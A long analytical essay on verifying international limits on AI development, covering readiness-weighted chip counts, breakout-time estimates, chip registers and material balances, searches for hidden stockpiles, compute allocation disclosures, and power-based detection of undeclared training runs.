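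The memory test can matter a lot for slow chips with plenty of memory. Fourteen chips with 96 gigabytes each would be covered even if each had only 15% of an H100's speed, making the group about as fast as two H100s. Scher and colleagues still consider speed the most important measure. They include memory mainly to prevent people from spreading prohibited training over many small groups of chips.

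Connections affect readiness more directly, because the same chips can have different delays for different tasks. Suppose a country has 100,000 H100-equivalents at sites with slow links. These chips might be ready to generate attempts for reinforcement learning within 14 days, if some well-connected chips elsewhere update the model. They might need 90 days of rewiring before they could do a large first training run. With a 90-day horizon, they count as about 84,400 H100-equivalents for reinforcement learning and zero for the first run. A regulator therefore needs a separate count for each type of training it wants to limit.

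For a large first training run, the regulator should also count each connected site separately. Ten sites with 10,000 chips each count as one cluster of 100,000 only if the owner can train efficiently across them. Adding the sites together is more reasonable for reinforcement learning, much of which can run at separate sites.

Numerical precision introduces a larger error than many of these details. The figures of 40% utilisation and 989 trillion FLOP per second assume 16-bit numbers. An H100 is about twice as fast at 8-bit precision, and the draft agreement counts 8-bit operations in full. If the country in the example trained at 8-bit precision with the same utilisation, it would complete 10^27 FLOP in about 142 days instead of 240. That saves more time than the stockpile does at 16-bit precision.

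A regulator must also decide which chips to include. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that verification would face major problems if developers learned to pool gaming processors for large training runs. People have already pooled computers to mine cryptocurrency. Today, a country's gaming processors would have a very long readiness delay for frontier training and would count for almost nothing. A new method of distributed training could shorten that delay for millions of processors at once, so the count would need regular revision even if no new chips were sold.

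### Why models need a different record

Adding up stored models in the same way would give meaningless totals. Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them, and a second copy adds no new ability. If a rule added up the training compute of every copy, a thousand downloads of an open model trained with 10^25 FLOP would count as 10^28 FLOP. Deleting 999 of them would lower the total by 99.9% without reducing what the owner could do. Extra copies are useful only for running the model on more chips, and the chip count already includes those chips.

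Different models do not add up well either, unlike nuclear material, where two halves of a significant quantity make a whole one. Two models trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP each are not equivalent to one trained with 10^26, although a developer may sometimes gain something by merging them or using one to teach the other.

One published proposal does weight different kinds of compute for a single model. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests approximating a model's capability with a weighted sum of the logarithms of its training compute and its inference compute:

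capability measure = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

The weights a and b determine how much each type of compute contributes. If they are equal, ten times as much inference compute raises the measure by the same amount as ten times as much training compute. The paper calls the method imperfect. The method improves on counting training compute alone because it includes what a model can do when it spends longer on each answer. But it treats the amount of training as fixed, so it leaves out how much the model could improve with another week of training.

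A more useful record for an adaptable model is its distance from a specified capability. The record would name the capability, such as giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and then state:

- how much extra training compute the model needs to reach it
- how long preparation takes, including the collection of training data
- how much inference each answer may use
- the date and method of the assessment

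The record should list extra compute and preparation separately because more chips shorten only the training. If specialists need 30 days to write examples, a country waits those 30 days whether it has 1,000 H100s or 100,000. The record should also include a minimum training time, because training involves many steps in sequence and beyond some point adding chips no longer speeds it up.

The relevant figure for a country is the shortest distance to the capability from any model it can use, however many models it has. Unlike a chip in one country's warehouse, an open model counts for every country, so publishing the weights of one highly adaptable model can shorten the distance for all of them on the same day.

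Distances are harder to establish than chip counts because a test such as OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss shows only what one team achieved. If the team reaches the capability, the true distance is at most the compute it used, but a failed attempt gives no upper limit.

Recorded distances also become outdated as training methods improve. Ansari estimates that the compute needed for new models falls by a factor of three a year on the most demanding tests. If the extra compute needed for a stored model fell at the same rate, a distance of 2 × 10^26 FLOP would shrink to about 7 × 10^25 FLOP after a year. Even a slower decline would make a record unreliable after several years.

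### Combining the two into a breakout time

The chip count gives the work that a party could deliver by any date, and the model record gives the work it needs. The breakout time is therefore the shortest horizon H at which:

utilisation × H × R(H) ≥ extra training compute

A chip that is ready before the preparation is finished has to wait, so the formula uses the chip's readiness delay or the preparation time, whichever is longer.

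The next table compares two invented countries. The large one has the 100,000 running and 50,000 stored H100-equivalents from the earlier example, and the small one has 1,000 running chips and no stockpile. Both can switch their running chips to training in 7 days. The first model is stored, was trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and needs only 1% more training to reach the forbidden capability.

| Starting point | Extra compute | Preparation | Large country | Small country |
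|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptable model, data ready | 9 × 10^23 FLOP | None | 7 days | 33 days |
| Adaptable model, data not ready | 9 × 10^23 FLOP | 30 days | 30 days | 56 days |
| Less adaptable model | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 30 days | 89 days | 16 years |
| No suitable model | 10^27 FLOP | 30 days | 255 days | 80 years |

The large country has a hundred times as many running chips. If both countries have to train a new model, the large country needs less than a year and the other needs 80 years. If both have the adaptable model but not the data, their breakout times differ by less than four weeks. In that case, a limit on chips would do little to separate them, because the large country spends almost all of its 30 days on preparation. The large country's stockpile makes no difference in the first three rows, but in the last row it shortens the breakout time from 323 days to 255.

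The estimate of extra compute also affects the two countries' breakout times differently. If the adaptable model needed ten times as much extra compute as estimated, the large country's breakout time in the second row would rise only from 30 days to 33, while the small country's would rise from 56 days to 293. This estimate therefore matters more for a party with few chips, while for a party with many, an assessor should concentrate on whether the training data and methods already exist.

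The seven-day breakout time in the first row is probably too short. It allows about six hours for training on 100,000 chips, but it may be impossible to divide such a small run among so many. If the run could use only 10,000 chips efficiently, training would take 2.6 days and the breakout time would be nearly 10 days.

Using a capability on a large scale also takes more inference than showing it in a test. A country that wants to run thousands of copies of a model to search for software weaknesses needs enough chips for all of them, and more if each answer requires longer inference. In such cases, the forbidden level should specify an amount of use as well as a capability, and the assessor should add the time needed to run that much inference after training ends.

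The post *AI breakout time* on LessWrong comes closest to this approach. It considers several ways to define the limit of a pause, including a freeze at the current frontier, a list of dangerous capabilities, and caps on the chips a party may own or the compute in a training run. It argues that a threshold based on how long a skilled team would need to break out would be better than any of these. The chip count and the model record supply the two quantities such a threshold requires, but both depend on facts the parties have reason to hide from each other.

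## Verifying how many chips exist and how ready they are

A readiness-weighted count uses the number of chips in each group and the group's readiness delay, and the owner supplies both figures. Inspectors therefore have to check three claims: the declared chips are where the owner says they are, the owner has no large undeclared stock, and the stored chips would take as long to activate as the owner says. Inspectors could check the first claim today with methods from nuclear and missile treaties. The second is much harder to check because it concerns chips that inspectors haven't been shown. No published proposal seems to include a complete test for the third, but inspectors could adapt several existing methods.

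### Counting the declared chips

A missing chip matters because someone may be using it elsewhere. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, each country would have 120 days to find every group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents, move it into a declared facility and enter it in a register. The register would list the chips' location, type, number and connections, with serial numbers where available. The country would have to update the register at least every 90 days, announce any transfer of chips 14 days in advance and wait for approval from the agreement's technical body before making the transfer.

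Inspectors would not have to count every chip. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest visiting declared data centres and checking that a random sample of the expected chips is present. If a share m of the declared chips is missing, the chance that a sample of n chips includes none of the missing ones is about:

(1 − m)^n

If a country declares 5 million chips and 100,000 of them (2%) are missing, a random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. The sample has to cover all sites, so inspectors need to be able to reach them. The draft agreement suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any declared cluster from an international airport within 12 hours, and it forbids countries from spreading their chips over too many sites to monitor.

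A serial number on a case does not prove that the right chip is inside or that it works. Inspectors could switch on some of the sampled chips and test their speed. A more secure method would identify each chip by tiny manufacturing differences that nobody can copy, but Samar Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that this needs more research.

Inspectors can use seals and cameras to monitor chips between visits. A seal is a tag or enclosure that nobody can open without leaving a trace. Cameras can show whether anyone adds, removes or alters chips. The IAEA has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites, according to figures that Scher and colleagues quote.

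Inspectors could check what leaves a site they may not enter. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors stayed outside former missile factories but could weigh, and sometimes x-ray, large vehicles leaving them. Similar checks would suit military data centres, where the draft agreement allows foreign inspectors less physical access. But exit checks can't establish how many chips a site held at the start, so the count would be less reliable at the sites where a government could most easily hide chips.

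A chip could also report its own location. It would hold a secret key, and servers at known places would send it challenges that only this key can answer. No signal travels faster than light, so the time until the answer arrives limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time / 2

If a chip answers a server within 10 milliseconds, it is within 1,500 kilometres of that server. Comparing response times from several servers narrows the area, though usually to a region rather than a single building. This would help detect chips taken across a border.

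Ansari considers the software version of this method near-term, meaning it needs engineering but no fundamental research, and cites an estimate that several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Scher and Thiergart expect it to take two to four years. They assume an attacker with the resources of a major government, who might extract the key from one chip and use it to fake that chip's location. Existing chips such as the H100 have a suitable key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt it is secure enough.

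A chip in a crate can't report its location because it has no power or network connection. Verifying stored chips therefore requires seals, cameras and site visits, even if every running chip reports its location.

### Calculating how many chips are missing from the register

Inspectors can detect that 100,000 chips have left a country's declared stock by checking a sample of 150, but they can't detect chips the country never declared this way, however large the sample. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, lists this uneven burden of proof for negative claims among the main challenges of verification.

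Nuclear inspectors deal with it partly through a material balance, which compares the material a country should have with the material it declares. A version for chips would be:

undeclared chips = opening stock + chips made or imported − chips exported or destroyed − declared chips

The next table shows the calculation for one country, using invented numbers. Each uncertainty is one standard deviation, and the errors are independent, so the total uncertainty is the square root of the sum of the squared uncertainties.

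| Item | Chips | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Stock when tracking began | 3,000,000 | ±60,000 |
| Made or imported since | 2,200,000 | ±20,000 |
| Exported or destroyed since | 100,000 | ±30,000 |
| Expected stock | 5,100,000 | ±70,000 |
| Declared stock | 5,000,000 | Negligible |
| Gap | 100,000 | ±70,000 |

The gap could mean that the country has hidden 100,000 chips, but an honest country would show a gap at least this large about one time in 13. If inspectors raised the alarm only at gaps above 140,000 chips, they would wrongly accuse an honest country about 2% of the time and fail to detect a country that had hidden 100,000 chips about 70% of the time.

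Better records can reduce these errors. Inspectors can count chips one by one, rather than measuring them in bulk as they do uranium, so the figure for new chips could be almost exact. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, according to Scher and Thiergart. Under the draft agreement, inspectors would track each new chip from the production of its processor and memory through testing, packaging and assembly to a declared facility. Production would stop wherever they could not track the chips.

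Existing chips are the larger problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, a range nine times as wide as the gap in the example. Using public data, Epoch AI could not trace 22% of the world's frontier AI chips to an owner. Governments can trace more chips because they can demand sales records from chip makers, server companies and distributors. Customs data can also show which countries smuggled goods pass through, and Ansari rates this kind of analysis as usable today.

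Losses are the easiest item to falsify, since a country could report working chips as broken. To guard against this, the draft agreement counts broken chips until their destruction is certified. It also bans the resale of their parts without permission.

Scher and colleagues point out that the danger from untracked chips depends on their number, not their share of the total. The share shrinks as the number of tracked chips grows, but the number of untracked chips falls only as old ones wear out or inspectors find them. AI chips typically stay in service for a few years, so uncertainty about the initial stock should shrink over time even if nobody finds the untracked chips.

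### How much a 2% error matters

If we assume that one large country has 5 million H100-equivalents, a 2% error in the count would be 100,000 chips. At 40% utilisation, that many chips could reach the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. Epoch AI estimates that the whole world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. If each equalled one H100, which is a simplification, a 2% error would be about 404,000 chips, which could reach the threshold in about a week at the same utilisation.

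If other countries need 180 days, inspectors would have to know the stock to within about 16,300 H100-equivalents to make sure that hidden chips take at least that long to deliver 10^26 FLOP. That margin is 0.33% of a stock of 5 million, or 0.08% of 20.2 million. For the draft agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP, the permitted error would be a hundred times smaller, or about 163 chips. A material balance is unlikely ever to be that precise, so for low limits inspectors would have to rely on finding the chips.

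These figures assume the hidden chips already have power, cooling and a network, so they can start at once. If the 100,000 chips are in crates and need 120 days to activate, they count as 33,300 chips over a 180-day horizon and as zero over 90 days. To run them immediately, a country would also have to hide about 100 megawatts of power supply.

A readiness-weighted count is therefore less sensitive to chips hidden in storage than a count of chips owned, as long as inspectors know where there is spare power, including at declared data centres. An empty hall with 50 megawatts of power could take in 50,000 undeclared chips, so its owner should have to report the spare capacity even if it reports no chips for it.

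Small hidden sites remain a concern if an adaptable model already exists. A site with 9,000 H100s would need about 325 days to perform 10^26 FLOP, but only three days to add 1% to the training compute of a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

### Searching for hidden sites

Scher and colleagues rate satellite images and power monitoring as very useful for finding clusters of 10,000 or more H100-equivalents in another country. Such sites are large, give off a lot of heat and need substations and transmission lines. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them use about 70 megawatts before cooling. A government could hide the chips at a site that already uses a lot of electricity, so the search proposed in the draft includes visits to aluminium smelters and desalination plants.

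For clusters of 1,000 chips, Scher and colleagues rate satellite images as only somewhat useful and give power monitoring no rating. Neither method is much help in finding a stockpile, whatever its size, because chips in a warehouse use no power and produce no heat. About 200 shipping containers can hold 100,000 of Nvidia's latest GPUs, and the containers look like any other freight from above.

Scher and Thiergart trust these methods less. They think secret data centres would be too easy to build and AI chips too easy to hide among other computers, and they expect searches to find only very large sites, such as those with more than 50,000 chips. They prefer to track chips from the factory onwards. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, likewise treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods. Ansari adds that no published study has measured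 how often power monitoring wrongly flags other heavy computing as AI training. The draft agreement uses both approaches, which seems sensible because factory records cannot account for chips that smugglers have already moved.

Whistleblowers may be the best source of information about a warehouse of stockpiled chips. The draft agreement would offer them confidential reporting channels, protection from retaliation, and asylum for themselves and their families. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as very useful in international verification for clusters of every size down to 16 H100-equivalents. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple and nearly ready to use, but say their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are.

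A stockpile needs far fewer people than a data centre. If, hypothetically, each insider had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation in a given year, the chance of exposure would be 18% for a warehouse with 20 insiders and 99% for a data centre with 500. Real chances are not independent, since a government would select its most loyal staff. But the comparison suggests that a hidden stockpile becomes easier to detect as its owner prepares it for use, because that work requires builders, electricians and network engineers.

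A tip or a suspicious image can lead to a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to an undeclared site. Under the draft agreement, a country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and officials could watch the site and search departing vehicles in the meantime. A day is probably too short to remove a large stockpile unnoticed, but it may be long enough to reconfigure the equipment.

Each country would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year, so inspectors could use them to confirm a suspicion but not to search at random. Each inspection would also need the consent of every member of the agreement's Executive Council, which would at first consist only of the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, though a refusal would itself be suspicious and both countries' intelligence services would keep investigating.

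Scher and colleagues expect clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents to be monitored from the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the smallest by the second year. This conflicts with the text of the agreement, which gives countries 120 days for all clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. The difference may have little effect on the chip count, because most AI chips are in a few large sites. But a cluster of 100 H100-equivalents can matter when a stored model needs only a little more training.

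### Checking the delay of stored chips

Under a readiness-weighted limit, a country would gain from overstating how long its stored chips need before they can start. In the earlier example of 50,000 stored chips, declaring a delay of 120 days instead of the true 14 would lower the weighted count from 46,100 to 16,700 at a 180-day horizon. This false declaration hides as much capacity as failing to declare 29,400 chips that could start at once, even though every chip is present and has the right serial number.

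Inspectors can't measure a delay directly without letting the owner install the chips. They can check what is still missing, such as a power connection, racks or cables, and estimate how long the owner would need to supply it. They also have to consider how soon they would notice:

warning time = readiness delay − time until inspectors notice

If installation takes 14 days and inspectors visit every 30 days, training could begin up to 16 days before the next visit. If inspectors review camera images every day, they have about 13 days' warning. For chips that take 120 days to install, monthly visits still give 90 days' warning. As with nuclear material, inspectors can check stocks that take longer to prepare less often, so they don't need to watch every warehouse as closely as a finished data centre.

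Sealing racks of chips adds almost nothing to the time the owner needs to get them ready, because the owner can break a seal in minutes. However, an electronic seal that sends an alarm can cut the time until inspectors notice from weeks to hours. An ordinary seal shows the damage only at the next visit.

**Separate storage** of chips and networking equipment adds delay, because the owner has to bring them together, install the cables and test the connections. Inspectors would need an inventory of both stores and would seal each one. But the owner could have a second set of switches and cables elsewhere. The draft agreement's register covers the connections of declared clusters but does not clearly include spare networking equipment. Ordinary data centres use similar equipment, so a complete register of it would be much harder to keep than a register of AI chips.

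Power limits are probably the strongest evidence of a long delay, because a large grid connection takes so long to build. Inspectors would compare the capacity of the site's transformers, substations and generators with its current load to work out how many stored chips it could run. The owner could get around this limit by bringing in generators, taking power from another user or switching off older chips. The declared delay should therefore assume the fastest realistic option, and inspectors should also look for preparations at other sites.

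**Cabling inspections** apply to chips that are already installed. Scher and Thiergart favour dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow links between groups, to hamper large training runs. Inspectors could check the cables and watch them with cameras, without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart think this would take only minor changes to existing technology and call it one of the most promising methods if countries need verification soon.

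Ansari is more doubtful that such limits will work in the long run, because companies have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Scher and Thiergart also recognise that a change in training methods could defeat the limits. If that happened, the same cabling would indicate a shorter delay in a count that weights chips by readiness.

The draft agreement does little to lengthen delays. If inspectors can't tell what a group of chips is doing, the owner must switch the chips off and inspectors must confirm that they stay off. But chips that remain installed could restart within hours or days. Consolidation can even shorten delays by moving chips from small sites into large, powered and networked facilities, where inspectors can count them more easily but the owner can also use them together more quickly. Scher and colleagues accept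 this because other countries could watch such facilities more easily and disable them after a breach. A country that fears an attack might object to the register for the same reason.

One provision addresses future stockpiles by letting the Executive Council limit how many AI chips factories make each year. The limit would allow enough chips to replace old ones and expand modestly, but would keep a country from building up a large reserve and then leaving the agreement.

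### Which methods are ready

The table combines published estimates with a rough classification by stage. Ansari's scale runs from "currently deployable" through "near-term" and "requires R&D" to "speculative".

| Method | What inspectors need | What it shows | Main weakness | Published estimate | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register of serial numbers | Declarations from owners | Which chips should be where | Leaves out undeclared chips | Scher and Thiergart: under a year; Ansari: near-term | Proposed, with simple technology |
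| Counting on site | Access and a register | Whether declared chips are present | Labour and secrecy | Scher and Thiergart: under a year; Ansari: deployable | Exists |
| Seals, cameras and exit checks | Joint installation | Whether anyone moves or opens equipment | Do not prevent a breach | Scher and Thiergart: under two years for exit checks | Exists at nuclear sites |
| Location attestation | A secure key, servers, power and a connection | The chip's approximate location | Useless for chips in crates | Scher and Thiergart: two to four years; Ansari: near-term in software | Prototype |
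| Material balance | Production, trade and destruction records | The likely size of an undeclared stock | Old and smuggled chips | Ansari: trade analysis deployable | Proposed, with some data available |
| Satellite and power monitoring | Images and electricity data | Large running sites | Misses warehouses | Scher and Thiergart: under a year for satellites; Ansari: deployable for coarse detection by power use | Exists |
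| Challenge inspections | A credible suspicion and consent | Whether a suspected site holds chips | Few visits, possible veto | Ansari: physical inspection deployable | Exists in other treaties |
| Whistleblower programmes | Safe channels and protection | Hidden sites and false declarations | Few, loyal insiders | Baker and colleagues: ready to implement | Exists in other fields |
| Separate storage, sealed racks and power limits | Access to warehouses and power equipment | The shortest plausible delay | Spare equipment elsewhere | None known | Proposed, with simple technology |
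| Bandwidth limits and cabling inspections | Access and cameras | Which chips can train together | Training over slow links | Ansari: near-term outside the chip, speculative inside it | Proposed |

The reviews differ most on whether countries could rely on verification today. Harack and colleagues conclude that countries cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computation but could after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart think many agreements are probably verifiable even if countries need them very soon.

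Much of this gap comes from their assumptions about access. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will and let inspectors enter data centres to make up for missing technology. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and look for methods that would not expose it. Their verdict also covers verifying what chips compute, which requires workload records or other evidence from inside the machines. Counting chips and checking cables reveal less, so countries could probably agree to these checks earlier.

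Baker and colleagues take a position between the two. They expect whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work to provide some assurance with little preparation, but think a determined state could probably get around devices in or next to the chips until researchers make substantial progress. Ansari argues that such devices need not be tamper-proof if tampering leaves evidence, because even a government could hardly alter thousands of chips one by one. His main worry about governments is that they could tamper with chips during design or manufacture, which would affect a whole production run.

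The reviews also cover sites of different sizes. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for months. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites, so small sites need inspection too. The draft agreement covers sites as small as 16 H100-equivalents. Today's methods work best for the large projects that Baker and colleagues consider, so they are better suited to limiting large new training runs than to limiting further training of an adaptable model.

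## Verifying what running chips do and what stored models could become

An inspector who has counted 100,000 running H100s doesn't know how close their owner is to finishing a forbidden training run. The chips may be serving users, standing by as spares or already training. A readiness-weighted count gives nearly the same total in each case, because an owner can usually switch running chips to training within two weeks. The count leaves out any training the owner has already done. If the owner has secretly trained a model on 30,000 of the chips for 60 days at 40% utilisation, it has already completed about 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP would then need only another 11 days on the whole fleet, instead of 29 from the start.

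A count of capacity therefore needs an accompanying record of current use. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things inspectors could verify now or in the near future. Two proposals from November 2026 explain how companies could report their allocation and have auditors check it.

### Compute allocation disclosures

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report what share of their compute goes to AI research, safety research and serving customers. The aim is to slow AI development, for example by capping AI research at 10% of their compute.

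Lifland argues that almost any limit short of switching the chips off depends on such reports. For example, a rule might bar a company from using a new model internally until several months after training it. To enforce the rule, an auditor has to know that none of the company's chips are running the model, which means checking both that the visible chips do what the company claims and that the company has no hidden ones. Lifland has medium confidence in these arguments.

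*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes the procedure. A company logs each workload's GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour), chip type, time and user. It classifies each workload as research and development, inference for customers, inference for the company's own use, or monitoring. Research logs also point to the code, the datasets and any further jobs that the workload started. Inference logs record whether the output is later used in training, since a company could otherwise produce training data and log the work as inference for customers.

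The company then converts the hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalent hours. It uses AI classifiers and human reviewers to separate work that improves capabilities from work that doesn't. Work that advances both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities work. Dean and Larsen admit they have no precise definition of the boundary. In their example, the company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, 21% for serving customers (including 2% that feeds back into training), 4% for other research and 4% for safeguards. The remaining 7% is idle.

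A report every two weeks might state the conversion ratios, the estimated error and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects classified as outside capabilities research, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. If 5% of the compute in that category were misclassified, 30 draws would have a 79% chance of including at least one misclassified project, though someone would still have to recognise it from the description.

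Dean and Larsen argue that this basic procedure is too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to mislabel work or move it to somebody else's chips. They argue that with extra safeguards, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even under significant pressure, though no trial audit seems to have tested that figure. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist are fairly optimistic about a related problem, how cloud providers can detect developers splitting up workloads to avoid regulation.

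An error of 6% would matter much more for adapting existing models than for training new ones. If it means 6% of all GPU-hours, a company with 100,000 H100s could misreport about 2 million GPU-hours in two weeks. At 40% utilisation, a training run of 10^26 FLOP needs 70 million GPU-hours, so hiding it would take about 16 months of misreporting at that rate. Adding 1% to the training compute of a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP needs only about 630,000 GPU-hours, so the error in a single two-week report could hide three such runs.

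### Idle chips and warehouse stock

Dean and Larsen define idle compute as compute that is switched off or not in use. Their examples are hot spares (chips kept ready to replace failed ones), downtime and new racks that have not started work. They do not include chips stored in a warehouse. A stored chip adds no GPU-hours, so a company that reports only how it divides up its GPU-hours could leave out its whole stockpile.

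A readiness-weighted count needs more than a single idle percentage, because some idle chips take longer to put to use than others. The table splits the idle chips of an invented company with 100,000 installed H100s and another 50,000 in storage. The delays are also invented.

| Idle capacity | Chips | Readiness delay | Weighted count at 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot spares | 2,000 | 1 day | 1,990 |
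| Chips down for repair | 3,000 | 10 days | 2,830 |
| New racks not yet in use | 2,000 | 30 days | 1,670 |
| Warehouse stock | 50,000 | 120 days | 16,700 |

The company could truthfully report that 7% of its installed chips are idle, even though 38% of all the chips it owns are idle. A disclosure meant to support a weighted count should therefore give GPU-hours, the number of chips in each category, and their expected delay.

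Limits on allocation can also create idle chips. The AI Futures Project suggests a pause in which all compute serves outside customers, so companies would have to leave any chips not serving them idle. Companies might also produce training data in advance for a later run. The Institute for Progress would move compute from risky automated AI research to inference and new applications once that research crossed a set threshold. Under either plan, the count of available capacity would hardly change, because the owner could soon move the chips back.

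### Recomputing samples of the work

An auditor with employee-level access can read a company's logs, but a rival government would want independent evidence that the logs are true. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes compute accounting, in which a data centre's operator registers what its chips have done. A verifier confirms enough of the entries for the operator to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation.

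One way to confirm a log entry is to repeat the work. If the log shows the chips ran a certain model for users, the verifier can run the same model on some of the same requests and compare the answers. Exact matches are rare, because chips round their results and the order of additions varies with the load. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model answered one prompt 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers, although it always chose the most likely next word.

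The proposed solution is to compare answers token by token (a token is a word or part of a word). Models usually choose tokens partly at random, so the operator and the verifier start from the same random seed. Over 98% of the tokens then match. The method detected a compressed version of a model almost without error within 300 tokens. Small deviations were harder to detect when the operator and the verifier used different types of chip. A verifier can process a finished answer all at once, so checking it is often three to five times as fast as generating it.

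A match confirms which model produced the recorded answers, but it doesn't show what else the chips did. For that, the verifier has to estimate how many chip-hours the confirmed work should have taken. Baker and colleagues list this estimate as an open research problem. If an operator could plausibly claim that its software runs at 30% utilisation when the true figure is 40%, it could use a quarter of its chip-hours for something else.

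### Signed records and proofs

Sampling works only if the operator can't rewrite the log after learning which entries the verifier wants to see. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes a system for rival states that uses network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable. For each record, the tap computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record. The verifier receives the signed hashes, and the operator keeps the data. Later, the verifier picks records at random, and the operator has to submit them to a secure facility, where computers supplied by both sides repeat the work and release only an answer in an agreed format.

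Cankaya presents this proposal as a working draft and asks other researchers to find faults in it. The proposal requires guards, cameras and cabling inspections, but no new AI chips. Cankaya also doubts that reports on how compute is divided between training and inference would be enough to detect covert development by a state, and so wants evidence that identifies each workload. This is a serious objection to using Dean and Larsen's percentages in a treaty. It is weaker within one country, where auditors can question staff and courts can punish false reports.

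*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a tap on the links between a data centre and the outside world. This tap would make it harder to take the results of secret work out of the building, but it would not directly prevent the work. Taps between the chips could also record data from the computation itself.

Cryptographic proofs could one day replace the secure facility. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation is correct without revealing the data behind it. Such proofs are still extremely slow for language models. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs 2,646 seconds (about 44 minutes) per token for a model with 7 billion weights. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) covers models with up to 70 billion weights by proving only samples of the computation. Its proofs apply to a standardised replay, so they don't show that the original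 computation took place. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims to prove computations run for real customers, with proofs that anyone could check on an ordinary computer while the model's weights and design stay secret.

### Measuring power

Power use can reveal work that is missing from the logs. In training, but not in inference, the chips regularly stop processing data to update the model's weights, and this changes the current they draw.

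In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 17 language models and 25 other workloads for five seconds at a time. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models it had not seen before. They also tried four ways of disguising training as inference, which slowed the training by 28% to 69%. An improved detector caught three of them at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model, or at least 98% of the time with an extra rule.

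*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as temperature and memory use. Collecting them does not measurably slow the chips. Gargiulo and Kulp object that the operator's own software supplies these readings and could forge them, whereas an inspector can own the probe.

A detector trained on known disguises may miss a new one. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) therefore uses a monitor that relies on recordings of permitted work only and flags everything that looks different. On one H200 running a very small model, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds. It can fail without warning if the operator tampers with the original recordings. Kimpson did not test it against an operator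 who adapts to it.

The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 chips, each with a probe, would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors would have to combine signals from many chips before acting on them.

One meter for a whole data centre would be far simpler. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter that takes at least two readings a second to detect the regular rhythm of a large training run. It detected at least 96% of undisguised runs within five minutes. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but the meter detected at least 87% of runs disguised this way within a day. In small experiments, that disguise raised the compute needed for the same result by 93% to 267%.

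These results come from simulated data, and other equipment with a similar rhythm could trigger the meter. In the simulation, the main training run accounts for 90% of the AI workload's peak power, and smaller training and fine-tuning jobs count as normal background. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether the meter would detect a short run that uses a small part of the fleet to improve a stored model.

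Recomputation and power probes are probably the closest to practical use of the methods that researchers have tested, but the tests involved few chips and no hostile government. Ansari rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or control inference. Commercial providers already use the underlying technology for 15 of them, but he considers none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself.

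### What records can prove about stored models

Inspectors can see when a chip is missing from a rack, but copying a model's weights doesn't change the original. Even a model with a trillion weights fits on one ordinary disk drive. Inspectors can use a hash to confirm that a declared file is the one registered earlier. They can't use hashes to show that no other copies exist, and a search for the registered hash would miss a copy with even one changed weight.

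Scher and Thiergart suggest closely monitoring a data centre and using strong security to keep model weights from leaving it. This could limit how many copies of a new model exist, but it comes too late for open models and those already stolen.

Training records can show a good deal about how a model was developed. During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Cankaya wants a treaty to be able to verify a rule requiring developers to register hashes of every checkpoint and of the training data used between them. An inspector could then pick two neighbouring checkpoints, repeat the training from the earlier one and check whether the result matches the later one. A close match would support the developer's claims about the data and compute used.

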